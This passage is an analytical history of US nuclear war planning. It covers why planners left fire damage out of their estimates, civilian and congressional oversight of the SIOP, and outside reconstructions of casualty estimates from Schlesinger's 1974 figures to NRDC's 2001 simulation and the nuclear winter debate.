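Eden disagrees about Nagasaki. She cites Postol's description of the city as "Hiroshima in a fireplace," because it lies in a sloping valley that acted as a flue. Brode and Small, who wanted planners to count fire, took a position in between, writing that Nagasaki had smaller, separate fires, some of which became small firestorms. The planners therefore had some reason to doubt that a fire would always form, but this did not justify entering its damage as zero, since they handled unreliable missiles by estimating the odds.

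Other parts of the government studied fire. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalog of papers, lists a 190-page study of nuclear fire effects from January 1964, which the government declassified in 2003. It also lists annual meetings at which civil defense contractors, who were working to protect American cities, presented models of fire spread and analyses of firestorms. The staff in Omaha that was planning the destruction of Soviet cities continued to base its damage estimates on blast.

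### The attempt to add fire

In the late 1970s Brode persuaded the Federal Emergency Management Agency to pay for exploratory work on predicting fire damage. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for weapons-effects research, then took up the work. In a June 1983 report for that agency, Brode and Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. They emphasized that a nuclear explosion lights so many fires at once that uncertainty about how a single fire spreads matters much less. Later that year scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter," and the research then received more money.

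By the early 1990s Brode's team was working with the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the target planning staff. They predicted the combined fire and blast damage to 50 sample targets and then to 300, and showed how to fit the results into the VNTK system. Eden writes that in early 1991 the government came close to using fire predictions in the war plan. It had shelved the project by the end of the year.

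Her summary gives two causes: the Cold War was ending, and the project's supporters could not convince senior officers that the change was necessary or feasible. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the target planning staff, canceled further research. He did not think fire was predictable or that the planners needed it. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. He told Eden that the attack was already devastating and fire could only make it worse.

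Planning for blast alone makes sense for a commander who has to guarantee that a target is destroyed, because any fire only adds to the damage he promised. But the same assumption leads people to underestimate how many civilians will die and overestimate how many weapons are needed. Colley judged the omission by the planners' own task, for which it did no harm.

When Burr wrote about the decision in 2004, the documents behind it were still classified, so Colley's reasons come mainly from Eden's interviews.

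### Organizational frames

Eden explains the omission by arguing that organizations solve the problems they set out to solve. She uses the term "organizational frame" for how an organization defines a problem and decides what counts as a solution. The Air Force wanted to know how to destroy a particular structure, and its frame was blast damage. It hired civil engineers who understood how structures fail. They produced good predictions of blast and none of fire, and their success strengthened the frame. Because analysts had spent years learning to predict blast but not fire, blast came to seem predictable by nature and fire unpredictable.

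Such a frame persists in what Eden calls knowledge-laden routines, the standard procedures that carry an organization's expertise. Bakich noted in a short review, *Whole World on Fire*, that these routines are especially hard to change when the consequences of not changing are small or slow to appear. Nuclear targeting is an extreme case, since only a war could have shown that the damage predictions were wrong.

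Secrecy is a secondary cause in Eden's account. She traces the frame to bombing doctrine and engineering practice, but describes its development as partly "sealed off from the public through secrecy and opacity." As a remedy, she proposes "democratic accountability and open professional oversight." Her examples are two skyscrapers, the Citicorp Center in New York and the John Hancock Tower in Boston, whose serious design errors engineers corrected immediately. The physics of nuclear fire was public, but an outside fire scientist could not easily learn that the war planners had left it out, or what evidence they had relied on. Habit could have preserved the omission even without secrecy, so organizational frames are a rival explanation as well as a complementary one.

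Zimmerman read the book as an accusation of conspiracy. Eden replied in the letters that she had argued vigorously against explaining the omission by organizational interests, let alone by a plot. Brode and Lewis, who would probably have known of a plot, both said there was none, and Lewis called what happened a kind of "group-think." Smith's 1957 calculation supports them. The arguments of 1961 fit Eden's view less well, because the services that asked for fire damage to be counted also wanted Strategic Air Command to have fewer weapons. Organizational interests may help explain who challenged the omission, even if they did not cause it.

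### How predictable is a mass fire?

Zimmerman's more serious objection was that planners could not have used fire predictions that did not exist. He wrote that reliable calculations of mass fires appeared only in the 1980s, and he attributed the omission before then to ordinary government inertia. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives him some support. It described mass fires as intensely studied but found "no basis for estimating" their probability.

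Brode thought that early atomic targeting might have been different if the government had worked as hard on fire as on blast. According to Zimmerman, Eden's book quotes Brode as saying that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. He may be right, but he was judging the prospects of his own field in hindsight. The calculations were lacking partly because the government decided not to pay for them, and their absence can't explain what happened after 1983. Zimmerman conceded that the targeting agencies did not change for five decades, even when they had good new information.

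The disagreement about the physics continues. Eden holds that a mass fire creates its own environment, so weather makes little difference except in rare cases such as torrential rain. She also holds that the range of a mass fire is no more uncertain than the range of blast. According to a 1990 Defense Nuclear Agency guide she cites, predictions of blast range could be off by as much as 30 percent either way.

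Brode and Small's published estimates of fire range were less precise than estimates of blast range. For a 50-kiloton explosion over a generic city, they gave a 95 percent chance that the distance at which half the area burned out would fall between 2 and 6 miles. The upper figure is three times the lower one. For blast, a 30 percent error either way makes the longest range less than twice the shortest. Brode and Small expected a narrower range for a particular city in particular weather, but a war planner, who knows the city, has to write the plan months before anyone knows the weather. Postol also described the radius of the fire zone as very uncertain.

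The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives the usual conditions for a firestorm:

- at least 40 kilograms of combustible material per square meter
- half the buildings burning at the same time
- wind below 3.6 meters per second, or about 8 miles per hour
- a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometers, or half a square mile

One survey that the National Academies cite put American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square meter, well short of the first condition. But the threshold comes from a handful of wartime fires, of which Hiroshima had the lowest estimate, at 39 kilograms. Postol also argued that sprawling American cities could produce similar conditions. The National Academies conclude that a nuclear explosion could cause either a firestorm or a conflagration, which is a fire that moves with the wind. A conflagration might burn just as many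 buildings but would give people more time to escape, so uncertainty about which would form affects estimates of deaths more than estimates of damage to a factory.

Some official interest in fire continued after the 1991 decision. Brode wrote an 83-page guide to nuclear fire for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000 and spoke on fire damage at a workshop in Albuquerque in September 2004. By October the SIOP no longer existed, but Eden learned that month that the strategic war plan still did not count fire as a way of destroying targets and that no program existed to add it. A small effort to predict unintended fire damage continued. The government does not appear to have said publicly since then whether its planners now count fire.

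## Civilian review and what it found once it had access

Most of the people who criticized the early SIOP belonged to a rival service or could only give advice. To review a war plan properly, civilians need three things:

- Access: they can read the plan itself, including which weapons go to which targets, and not just hear a briefing about it.
- Skill: they know enough about weapons, targets and probability to test what they read.
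- Authority: they can change the plan or order the planners to change it.

Few civilians ever had access, skill and authority together. Kistiakowsky had access and skill when he visited Omaha in 1960, but he could only make recommendations to Eisenhower. Presidents had the authority but could not spend weeks checking aim points.

Civilian officials could also have less authority in practice than they had formally. Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, a blogger's notes on Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb*, describes an argument in the Kennedy administration over how many Minuteman missiles to buy. Kaysen thought new, lower estimates of Soviet missile strength justified a smaller American force. McNamara agreed that the analysis was sound but said he couldn't recommend fewer than 1,000 missiles without provoking a rebellion from the Joint Chiefs. He had already cut the Air Force's request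 by more than half.

### Kissinger's search for smaller attacks

SIOP-63 set the pattern for American war plans until the mid-1970s. On January 27, 1969, a week after his inauguration, Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon with his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for a briefing on the current version. Both men were startled, partly because they could not imagine using any of the attack options in a real crisis. Burr (2005) published documents on their response in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*.

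The planners sorted targets into three groups. Alpha covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, along with the top military and political control centers. Bravo covered other military forces outside cities. Charlie covered 70 percent of urban industry and the nuclear forces in cities. The table gives approximate figures for the five attack options in 1971.

| Attack option | Weapons | Installations |
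|---|---|---|
| Preemptive: Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive: Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive: Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory: Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory: Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Even if a president chose to spare the cities, the attack would be large. The smallest preemptive attack used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. Alpha alone required nearly two weapons per installation. Adding Charlie to the other two groups required only 700 more weapons for 4,300 more installations, some of which were close enough together to be hit by a single explosion.

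In May 1969, Nixon rehearsed a nuclear war aboard the plane he would have used to command one. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions about the "kill results" and was obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths."

Kissinger tried to get smaller options by asking for studies. The Joint Chiefs replied in 1969 that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird forwarded their report with a covering memorandum, on which Kissinger wrote, "What does this mean?" Another study, which Kissinger requested that July, found a more serious problem: the country's command centers could carry out a prepared attack but were not capable or survivable enough to run a limited nuclear war. The president could lose contact with his forces after the first exchange, and smaller options would then be of little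 use.

In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Omaha to learn more. General Bruce Holloway, who commanded SAC and directed the target planning staff, cabled Washington that the briefings had gone well and that the briefers had "deliberately not gone into" certain aspects of the SIOP. Holloway didn't name those aspects, and they may have been operational details of the kind ESI protected. But Kissinger had come on behalf of the president, and the planners decided how much he would learn.

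Kissinger still caught one doubtful claim, SAC's identification of the SA-5, a Soviet antiaircraft missile, as a defense against ballistic missiles. He told a colleague that he had made the briefers "back up." The claim could have affected the number of weapons in the plan. Unredacted (2017) reported from a SAC history that in the late 1960s the command aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of its intercontinental missiles, at Soviet antimissile sites. If planners had put SA-5 sites in the same category, the mistake could have led them to assign many warheads to those sites.

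Kissinger's authority depended on Nixon, who at first showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger asked in July 1970 for a study of what he called the "horror strategy." A few weeks later, Laird ordered the Joint Chiefs to analyze the SIOP with help from Gardiner Tucker, the civilian head of the Pentagon's systems analysis office. They finished in April 1971.

A White House committee drew on that analysis and concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could not significantly limit the damage to the United States. Destroying nuclear forces was the plan's chief task, so the plan assigned most of the weapons to a task that, on this analysis, they could not accomplish.

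### The Foster panel and the directive of 1974

In early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, to lead a panel on whether the war plans were flexible enough for a crisis. The panel worked inside the Pentagon with the Secretary's backing, which Kissinger's staff had lacked. By July it had proposed adding "selective" and "limited" options to the existing large ones. If a war could not be kept small, the panel wanted American forces to reduce the enemy's remaining military power and its ability to recover, not just destroy its population and industry.

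Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff reviewed the work in January 1973. He thought the panel had said too little about what the limited options would be, but wanted to act quickly because nuclear policy had "for too long" been outside the president's control. Foster then led a second study, this time for several agencies, and finished it in June.

Some objections were to the idea itself. State Department staff warned that planning for controlled escalation might weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, observed that the Soviets could escalate through a misunderstanding. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor at SAC, doubted that the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. Kissinger wrote on the State Department's paper that it was good, "though I disagree with much of it."

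On January 17, 1974, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which ordered a wide range of limited options. By then James Schlesinger, the new Secretary of Defense, had described parts of the policy to reporters. His remarks set off a public argument in Washington, Moscow and Western Europe, although he had not revealed a target list or a bomber route.

Schlesinger issued detailed guidance in April 1974, and the target planning staff's new plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. By then, seven years had passed since Nixon's first briefing, and he had resigned. The planners were responsible for only part of the delay. Meyer had said in April 1973 that designing limited options required a presidential directive, and the White House took five years to produce one. General Weinel, the director of the Joint Staff, had estimated that the planners would then need up to two years,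 partly because they had to work out which targets mattered most, and they took about that long. Kissinger had told the Joint Chiefs in August 1973 to begin without waiting for Nixon's signature, so the work may have been able to finish sooner.

The new guidance changed the president's choices more than it changed how planners calculated damage. Damage expectancy could still be 90 percent or higher, and planners still counted only blast. Schlesinger's guidance described the limited options only in general terms, and Burr considers the Pentagon's effort to supply them "not altogether successful."

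### How a plan could depart from its guidance

Presidents Carter and Reagan also later issued Presidential Directive 59 and National Security Decision Directive 13, which "attempted to give top-level ..." to targeting (National Security Archive, 2020). To find out whether the planners had followed a directive, someone had to trace it down to individual aim points.

*Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, describes how the president's guidance became the war plan, the SIOP. The guidance was usually broad. The Secretary of Defense turned it into a document of fewer than 20 pages. The Joint Staff expanded that into an annex of about 250 pages, and the target planning staff then spent about 18 months writing the SIOP. At each stage, the people writing the longer document had to interpret the shorter one. A civilian who read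 all of the president's guidance and found nothing wrong with it still would not know how many weapons the planners had assigned to Kiev.

A few civilians in the Pentagon's International Security Policy office oversaw the plan. The planners consulted them about changes to the guidance and briefed them on specific targets while work was under way. At the end, the civilians received a summary presentation and judged from it whether the plan complied with the guidance. President George H. W. Bush also heard briefings on the plan in 1989 and 1990.

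The process was also much better at finding shortages than excess. The guidance set damage levels for individual targets but not for a whole attack option. Planners were mainly supposed to make the best use of the weapons they had. If officials found the expected damage unacceptably low, they would probably ask for more weapons. GAO described no corresponding step for reducing the force when the plan did more damage than necessary. In 1961 the Pacific commander's representative in Omaha had made much the same complaint.

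Reviewers needed skill to see how much depended on the inputs. The Defense Intelligence Agency had several times changed its estimates of how well some Soviet targets could withstand an explosion, and only one of these changes resulted from Soviet work on the targets. Suppose a weapon has an 80 percent chance of arriving and a 90 percent chance of destroying its target if it does. Its overall chance of destroying the target is 72 percent, and two weapons give a damage expectancy of 92 percent. If analysts then decide that the target is sturdier and lower the chance of destruction on arrival to 60 percent, the overall chance falls to 48 percent. Planners now need four weapons instead of two to reach at least 90 percent, even though the target has not changed. A reviewer who saw only the final damage figure would have no reason to ask about the estimate behind it.

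Guidance could also fall out of date. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012), an update of the earlier fact sheet, found that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had last issued his nuclear guidance in 2004. The Secretary of Defense had issued new guidance in May 2008, and Joint Staff officials acknowledged that the chairman should then have updated his. They had postponed the update to wait first for a review of nuclear policy and then for new instructions from the president.

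### The Miller review

Franklin Miller, a Pentagon civilian, led the review that came closest to combining access, skill and authority. A review of Kaplan's *The Bomb* published by the Arms Control Association singles out the book's detailed account of how Miller and other Pentagon civilians made deep cuts in the number of strategic weapons in the late 1980s.

GAO's account is much shorter. In November 1989, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and Joint Chiefs chairman Colin Powell ordered a major review of how the planners chose SIOP targets. It ended in May 1991. This appears to be Miller's review, although GAO did not name him.

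The joint order probably helped the reviewers a great deal in getting access. The target planning staff worked for the Joint Chiefs, and in 1970 its officers could decide what to tell a White House visitor. They would have found it much harder to withhold parts of the plan from civilians whose review their own chairman had ordered. The reviewers could also get the guidance changed, because Cheney had the power to approve it.

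Pentagon officials told GAO that the review had led to significant changes in the guidance, but they gave no details. GAO therefore could not report how much duplicated targeting the reviewers had found or how many weapons they had saved.

The fact sheet does show where duplication could occur. NATO's commander in Europe, for example, had a separate nuclear plan. A few years earlier, the Pentagon and NATO had compared that plan with the SIOP and removed the overlaps they found. Nobody compared French plans with the SIOP, because France did not commit its nuclear forces to NATO.

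The target categories could also produce less obvious duplication. They included tank storage yards, tank factories, the steel industry and electric power, so a planner who worked through them one at a time could attack the Soviet tank force at every stage of its production. Each strike would comply with the guidance, and only someone who looked at the categories together would ask whether a tank factory without steel or electricity needed its own warhead.

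There is some evidence that civilian guidance had begun to affect the plan. According to GAO, officials had previously revised the SIOP mainly because American forces or enemy targets had changed. More recently, changes in the guidance had also required revisions.

### Butler reads the plan

General Lee Butler took command of SAC in January 1991, while the review was under way. He was a military officer, not a civilian, but he had full access, expert knowledge and direct authority over the planners. He had spent years in the bomber force and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, had commanded a bomb wing in 1983, but he was new to the plan as a whole.

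In a talk after his retirement, General Lee Butler said he was "absolutely horrified" to learn that the plan covered 12,500 targets (*General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*). He decided to examine every one in detail, which took three years, but within three months he had concluded that the plan was the "most grotesque and irresponsible war plan" ever devised, except perhaps for its Soviet counterpart.

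If Butler was counting installations rather than aim points, the total had nearly doubled since 1971 and more than tripled since SIOP-62. Butler had come to regard the plan as madness, but his background makes his account hard to dismiss. A wing commander needed to know his own crews' targets but not the thousands of others, so an officer could rise almost to the top of SAC without ever having a reason to ask what the combined effect of all the strikes would be.

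### Separating the review from the end of the Cold War

The total US stockpile fell from 19,008 nuclear weapons in 1991 to 5,113 in September 2009, according to GAO. Most of that decline had causes other than the work of Miller's team, including the Soviet Union's collapse, treaties between Washington and Moscow, and cuts Bush made on his own authority. Nautilus Institute's *STRATCOM's View* (2001) dates Bush's cuts to September 1991 and January 1992, after the targeting review had ended.

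The order of events suggests that the review had an effect separate from that of the Soviet collapse. GAO reported that Frank Carlucci, Cheney's predecessor, had also revised large portions of the targeting guidance. Carlucci left office in January 1989, ten months before the Berlin Wall opened, so civilians were changing the guidance before the Soviet bloc fell apart. The review itself ended seven months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and GAO's September 1991 fact sheet still described the Soviet nuclear arsenal as the most formidable the United States had ever faced. Butler also reached his verdict while the Soviet Union still existed, so his objection was not simply a response to its collapse.

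The two causes overlap in Eastern Europe. The Berlin Wall opened in the same month that Cheney and Powell ordered the review, and officials told GAO that the reviewers had taken events in the region into account. Removing a Polish airfield from the target list would have been a response to political change, while cutting a second or third warhead assigned to a Soviet airfield would have been a correction to the plan. A single total for the weapons saved would combine both kinds of reduction.

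A lower requirement also didn't shrink the arsenal by itself. In 1991 American missiles and bombers could carry 13,326 strategic warheads and bombs. The START treaty, which Bush signed that July, would limit each side to 6,000 under its counting rules. The negotiations had begun years before the review, but the Joint Chiefs could more easily accept that limit if they needed fewer weapons for the SIOP.

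After the review, much of the analysis returned to Omaha, where U.S. Strategic Command had replaced SAC in June 1992. The new command carried out its own studies of how large a force it needed, so the command that would use the weapons was again the main source of advice on how many it should have. One of these studies, in 1993, largely determined the outcome of the Clinton administration's 1994 review of nuclear policy, according to Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001).

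### What Congress could see

Congress has authority over nuclear forces because it pays for them, but it has had very little access to the plans for using them. SAC estimated its future weapons needs starting from the current SIOP's targets, so a legislator who couldn't see the target list couldn't check the reasons for a request for new missiles.

Senator John McCain and Representative John Kasich had asked GAO for the 1991 fact sheet, which was to describe the targeting process, including how closely civilians oversaw it. The Pentagon did not let the auditors see the details of the plan or the policy documents that the planners used, so they had to rely on manuals, an overview briefing and interviews. GAO acknowledged that this limited its ability to verify that the process worked as officials described. Its finding that civilians provided regular oversight therefore rested largely on what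 the overseers and planners had told it. The Pentagon reviewed the draft and said it was factually accurate.

Twenty years later Congress passed a law requiring an update, and the auditors again did not get the plan or the main guidance documents. Instead, Pentagon officials wrote information papers for them, which the auditors checked by interviewing officials from the organizations that had prepared the papers. GAO considered this sufficient. It probably was for describing a process, but the papers and interviews couldn't show whether the plan contained duplicated targets. Outsiders could rebuild parts of the calculation from public data, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did in 2001, but could not compare the result with the real plan.

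Some members of Congress objected openly. In June 2000 Senator Robert Kerrey told the Senate that it needed the president's guidance and the details of the SIOP to make informed decisions about national security. He also wrote to Defense Secretary William Cohen to ask about the Pentagon's policy on congressional access. He never received a reply, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Guidance on Nuclear Targeting is "Tightly Controlled"*.

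The difficulty extends beyond war plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) notes that most of the classified information Congress holds comes from the executive branch and can be hard to obtain. Timing can matter as much as access. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (Garamendi, 2026) gives the example of a GAO report on extending the life of the Minuteman missiles, which bore directly on whether to buy their replacement. The classified version appeared in April 2025. The public version came out on September 10, when the year's defense bill had already left committee and was nearly finished on the House floor. Garamendi does not suggest that the delay was deliberate.

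John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman who has long served on the House Armed Services Committee, wants a smaller arsenal. He thinks excessive secrecy lets defenders of current policy claim that classified information supports them. But he attributes weak oversight mostly to other causes: few members take an interest in nuclear weapons, those who join the defense committees tend to be hawkish, and contractors lobby for new missiles while nobody profits from having fewer. Congress also held no public hearings on the delayed Sentinel missile program, although its cost overruns were public knowledge. If he is right, many members would not have used access to the war plan if they had been given it.

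### Who may see the plan in 2026

U.S. Strategic Command now writes the nuclear war plan. The most specific public answers about who may read it came after a House hearing in November 2011, when the plan was called OPLAN 8010. General Robert Kehler, who then led the command, said that only "our most senior leadership" had full access to every part. James N. Miller, the under secretary of defense for policy, said the Pentagon had distributed fewer than 20 copies of the president's instructions, on which the plan was based. He said there were fewer than 200 copies each of the related guidance from the Secretary of Defense and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

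Representative Michael Turner also asked how many people in the legislative branch had access to the guidance. Miller gave no number but replied that the Pentagon had shown it to members of Congress and senior staff only in "quite limited" instances and "under restrictive terms." The Federation of American Scientists noted that, as far as the public knew, the two branches had never settled whether Congress was entitled to the guidance. No later official statement appears to have replaced Miller's answers, so they remain the best public guide to access in 2026.

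The Joint Chiefs also still set the policy for protecting the category that replaced SIOP-ESI. Under the U.S. Navy's July 2023 rules for carrying out that policy, holders of the material send an annual report to a deputy director on the Joint Staff. The rules also added the commander of a Navy weapons school to the officials who can grant access, so an officer who needs the material for training can get approval within the Navy.

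A member of Congress who received a briefing on the plan might have trouble finding help to assess it. Garamendi reports that aides in House members' personal offices still cannot hold clearances for compartmented intelligence, and can only rarely hold the "Q" clearance that covers nuclear weapons data. The Senate allows one aide per office to hold the intelligence clearance. House members have to rely on committee staff or on the officials giving the briefing.

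## Checking the estimates without seeing the plan

People who have never seen a war plan can still check some of the government's estimates by rebuilding the calculations from public data, such as weapon yields, census figures and wind records. They can show whether an official number follows from its stated assumptions, and how much it would change if one of them were wrong. But they can't tell which targets are in the real plan, or how many weapons the planners have aimed at each.

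Outsiders more often lacked an official death toll to test than the physics needed to test it. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had published a detailed handbook on the physics, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, in 1957.

### Schlesinger's estimate of 1974

While defending limited nuclear options, Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee on March 4, 1974, that a Soviet strike on American military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey asked how the Pentagon had worked this out. Schlesinger returned on September 11 with computer calculations, and the Senate published the session as Schlesinger's *Briefing on counterforce attacks* (1975). The Pentagon now estimated that about 800,000 civilians would die if the Soviet Union fired a one-megaton warhead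 at each of the 1,054 American missile silos, assuming that Americans had extensive civil defense and used it.

The physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel described what happened next in *Limited Nuclear War*, a November 1976 article in Scientific American. Both had taken part in the dispute and opposed building missiles that could destroy Soviet silos, but most of their figures came from the Pentagon.

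Some senators still doubted the estimate and asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review it. OTA's panel, led by MIT president Jerome Wiesner, included Drell. In February 1975 the panel reported that the casualty figures were "substantially too low" because the Pentagon had paid too little attention to intermediate and long-term effects. It also found that the hypothetical Soviet attack was evidently not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible. An attack too weak to accomplish much might kill few civilians, but Soviet leaders would have had little reason to order it. The panel therefore asked the Pentagon to estimate the military damage as well as the deaths.

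The panel examined the Pentagon's own calculations, which the Pentagon then reran, so this was only partly an outside reconstruction. Henry Kelly of OTA also worked with von Hippel and the physicist Richard Garwin on an independent analysis, which they presented to the Senate that September. None of these reviewers needed the American war plan, because the targets were American silos.

### How the assumptions affected the death toll

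Most American silos were far from cities, so fallout would have caused most of the deaths from an attack on them. Fallout depends heavily on the height of the explosion. A weapon that explodes at the surface melts or vaporizes thousands of tons of soil and rock, which mix with its radioactive products and come down over hundreds of miles. The Pentagon found that surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts. The two were about equally effective against silos, but a Soviet planner had a reason to choose surface bursts because they did not have to be placed as precisely.

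The wind mattered almost as much. In one attack the Pentagon modeled, typical March winds produced three times as many casualties as typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel described an attack on a Missouri missile base, with two one-megaton surface bursts on each of its 150 silos. The zone in which fallout would kill people indoors reached the Illinois-Indiana border with winds averaging 20 miles per hour, and Virginia with winds averaging 60.

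The effect of shelter is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that the fallout from one megaton of fission spreads evenly over 1,000 square miles and arrives ten hours after the explosion. By Drell and von Hippel's figures, people outdoors then receive about 250 rems per hour. (A rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect, and 450 rems within a few days kills about half of those exposed.) The dose rate falls about sixteenfold for every tenfold increase in time. From these figures:

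- Outdoors, a person receives 450 rems in about two hours.
- On the ground floor of a house, which lets in a third of the radiation, it takes about eight hours.
- In a basement that lets in a twentieth, the total is only about 230 rems by the end of the fourth day.

But if a family moves upstairs from the basement on the fourth day, they receive nearly four times as much again by the thirtieth. So how long people stay sheltered matters as much as whether they have a shelter.

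The Pentagon's analysts had assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, that the rest would have the protection of an ordinary house, and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Drell and von Hippel thought this highly unlikely given the state of civil defense at the time. When the analysts halved the assumed protection, estimated deaths rose by more than 50 percent.

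### The revised figures

The Pentagon sent new estimates to the Senate on July 11, 1975. They appeared in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Analyses of effects of limited nuclear warfare* (1975), and an appendix to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) lists them attack by attack. The table covers attacks on the silos alone.

| Date of estimate | Weapons aimed at each silo | American deaths | Silos destroyed |
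|---|---|---|---|
| September 1974 | One of 1 megaton, with extensive civil defense | about 800,000 | not given |
| July 1975 | Two of 550 kilotons, both air bursts | up to about 4 million | not given |
| July 1975 | Two of 550 kilotons, one air burst and one surface burst | 5.6 million | 42% |
| July 1975 | Two of 3 megatons, one air burst and one surface burst | 18.3 million | 80% |
| July 1975 | Two of 3 megatons, both surface bursts | up to about 20 million | not given |

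The 5.6 million figure is seven times the 1974 estimate, but the total explosive power at each silo rose by only 10 percent, so most of the increase must have come from other assumptions. For this case, the analysts had cut the assumed protection from shelter by a quarter and assumed that half the weapons exploded at the surface. The further rise to 18.3 million came mainly from the larger weapons.

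The Pentagon also estimated deaths from a "comprehensive" attack that included bomber and submarine bases. The estimate was 3.2 million with good shelter. It was 6.7 million with poor shelter, even though that version assumed only air bursts over the silos and a lighter attack on the bomber bases. With very poor shelter and two surface bursts on each silo, the estimate was 16.3 million.

Schlesinger had been right that some limited attacks would kill fewer than a million people. The Pentagon estimated that hitting five military airlift bases with one warhead each would kill between 70,000 and 210,000 people, depending on the warheads' size and where they were aimed. He was also right that a limited attack would kill far fewer people than an all-out one. A later OTA summary of executive branch estimates put deaths from an attack on the silos at 1 to 10 percent of Americans. An attack that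 also hit other military targets and the economy would kill an estimated 35 to 77 percent without evacuation.

But the revised figures undercut his claim that a militarily serious strike on American missiles would kill relatively few people. The attack estimated to kill 18.3 million would still have left more than 200 of those missiles intact, along with the submarines at sea. None of these figures included later cancers, or deaths from the breakdown of food supplies and medical care.

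An older official estimate might have made senators suspicious sooner, but it remained secret until 1993. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) put American deaths at 56 million if the Soviet Union struck military targets with ground bursts. That attack covered military targets generally and involved different forces, so the estimate can't be compared directly with one for an attack on silos, but it was still a reason to ask questions.

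### The 2001 simulation of an attack on Russia

Outsiders had neither an official death toll for an American attack nor a target list. According to *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), the officials in charge of the SIOP refused in 2000 to tell senators, even in closed testimony, how many civilians an American nuclear attack on Russia would kill. McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues tried to work out the number for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

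They first compiled their own target list. Russia had become much more open since the Cold War, and they could use satellite photographs, maps, arms control declarations and declassified American documents. Their database had almost 7,000 possible targets. They combined it with census data, monthly wind patterns, and the Pentagon's published ratings of how well different structures withstand blast. They also compared their fallout model with measurements from three American nuclear tests. They ran the calculations on personal computers.

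The main simulation was an attack on Russia's nuclear forces, including missile silos, submarine and bomber bases, weapon stores, and command and communication sites. McKinzie and colleagues found that about 1,300 warheads could destroy most of those forces. The attack would cause 11 to 17 million civilian casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths. The results depended on the month, how much shelter people had, and the share of each weapon's energy that came from fission, which the team assumed to be between 50 and 80 percent.

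They also simulated an attack on Russian cities with either 150 warheads from land-based missiles or 192 from submarines. The attack used less than 3 percent of the American strategic arsenal and caused more than 50 million casualties, roughly 20 to 40 times as many per warhead as the attack on nuclear forces.

NRDC wanted to abolish the SIOP and cut the arsenal to hundreds of weapons. One of the project's stated aims was to show that attacking nuclear forces could kill almost as many millions of people as attacking cities. Its totals don't support this, since the city attack caused at least three times as many casualties, but they do support the narrower conclusion that an attack that deliberately spared cities would still kill millions of civilians, mainly through fallout. Because the method and assumptions were public, a reader who disliked NRDC's politics could change the inputs and see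 whether the conclusion held.

### Smoke and climate

In both earlier cases, outsiders worked with effects that the government already knew about. The most important effect that official estimates missed was the smoke from burning cities. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked for a study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war in 1974. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, the agency's summary of that study, noted that relatively few studies had looked at these effects. Scientists did not warn of a "nuclear winter" until 1983.

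Large fires carry soot high into the atmosphere. The soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which lifts it further. Rain can't wash it out once it rises above the weather, so it may stay for years. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures fall, and crops fail in countries that took no part in the war. The Pentagon's 1975 estimates of deaths left out everyone who would starve this way.

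The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped propose the idea of nuclear winter, argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer." He did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know. Ross traces how the argument developed in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). Large studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a superpower war would have catastrophic effects. University scientists took up the subject again in 2007 and found that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause harmful cooling. About a decade later, scientists at the American weapons laboratories again doubted that the cooling would be severe.

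Both groups largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross attributes much of the dispute to institutional interests, because the laboratories design nuclear weapons and nuclear winter is an argument against using them. He acknowledges that the university scientists were not politically neutral either. These interests may explain which uncertainties each group emphasizes, but they aren't evidence about how high the smoke from a burning city would rise.

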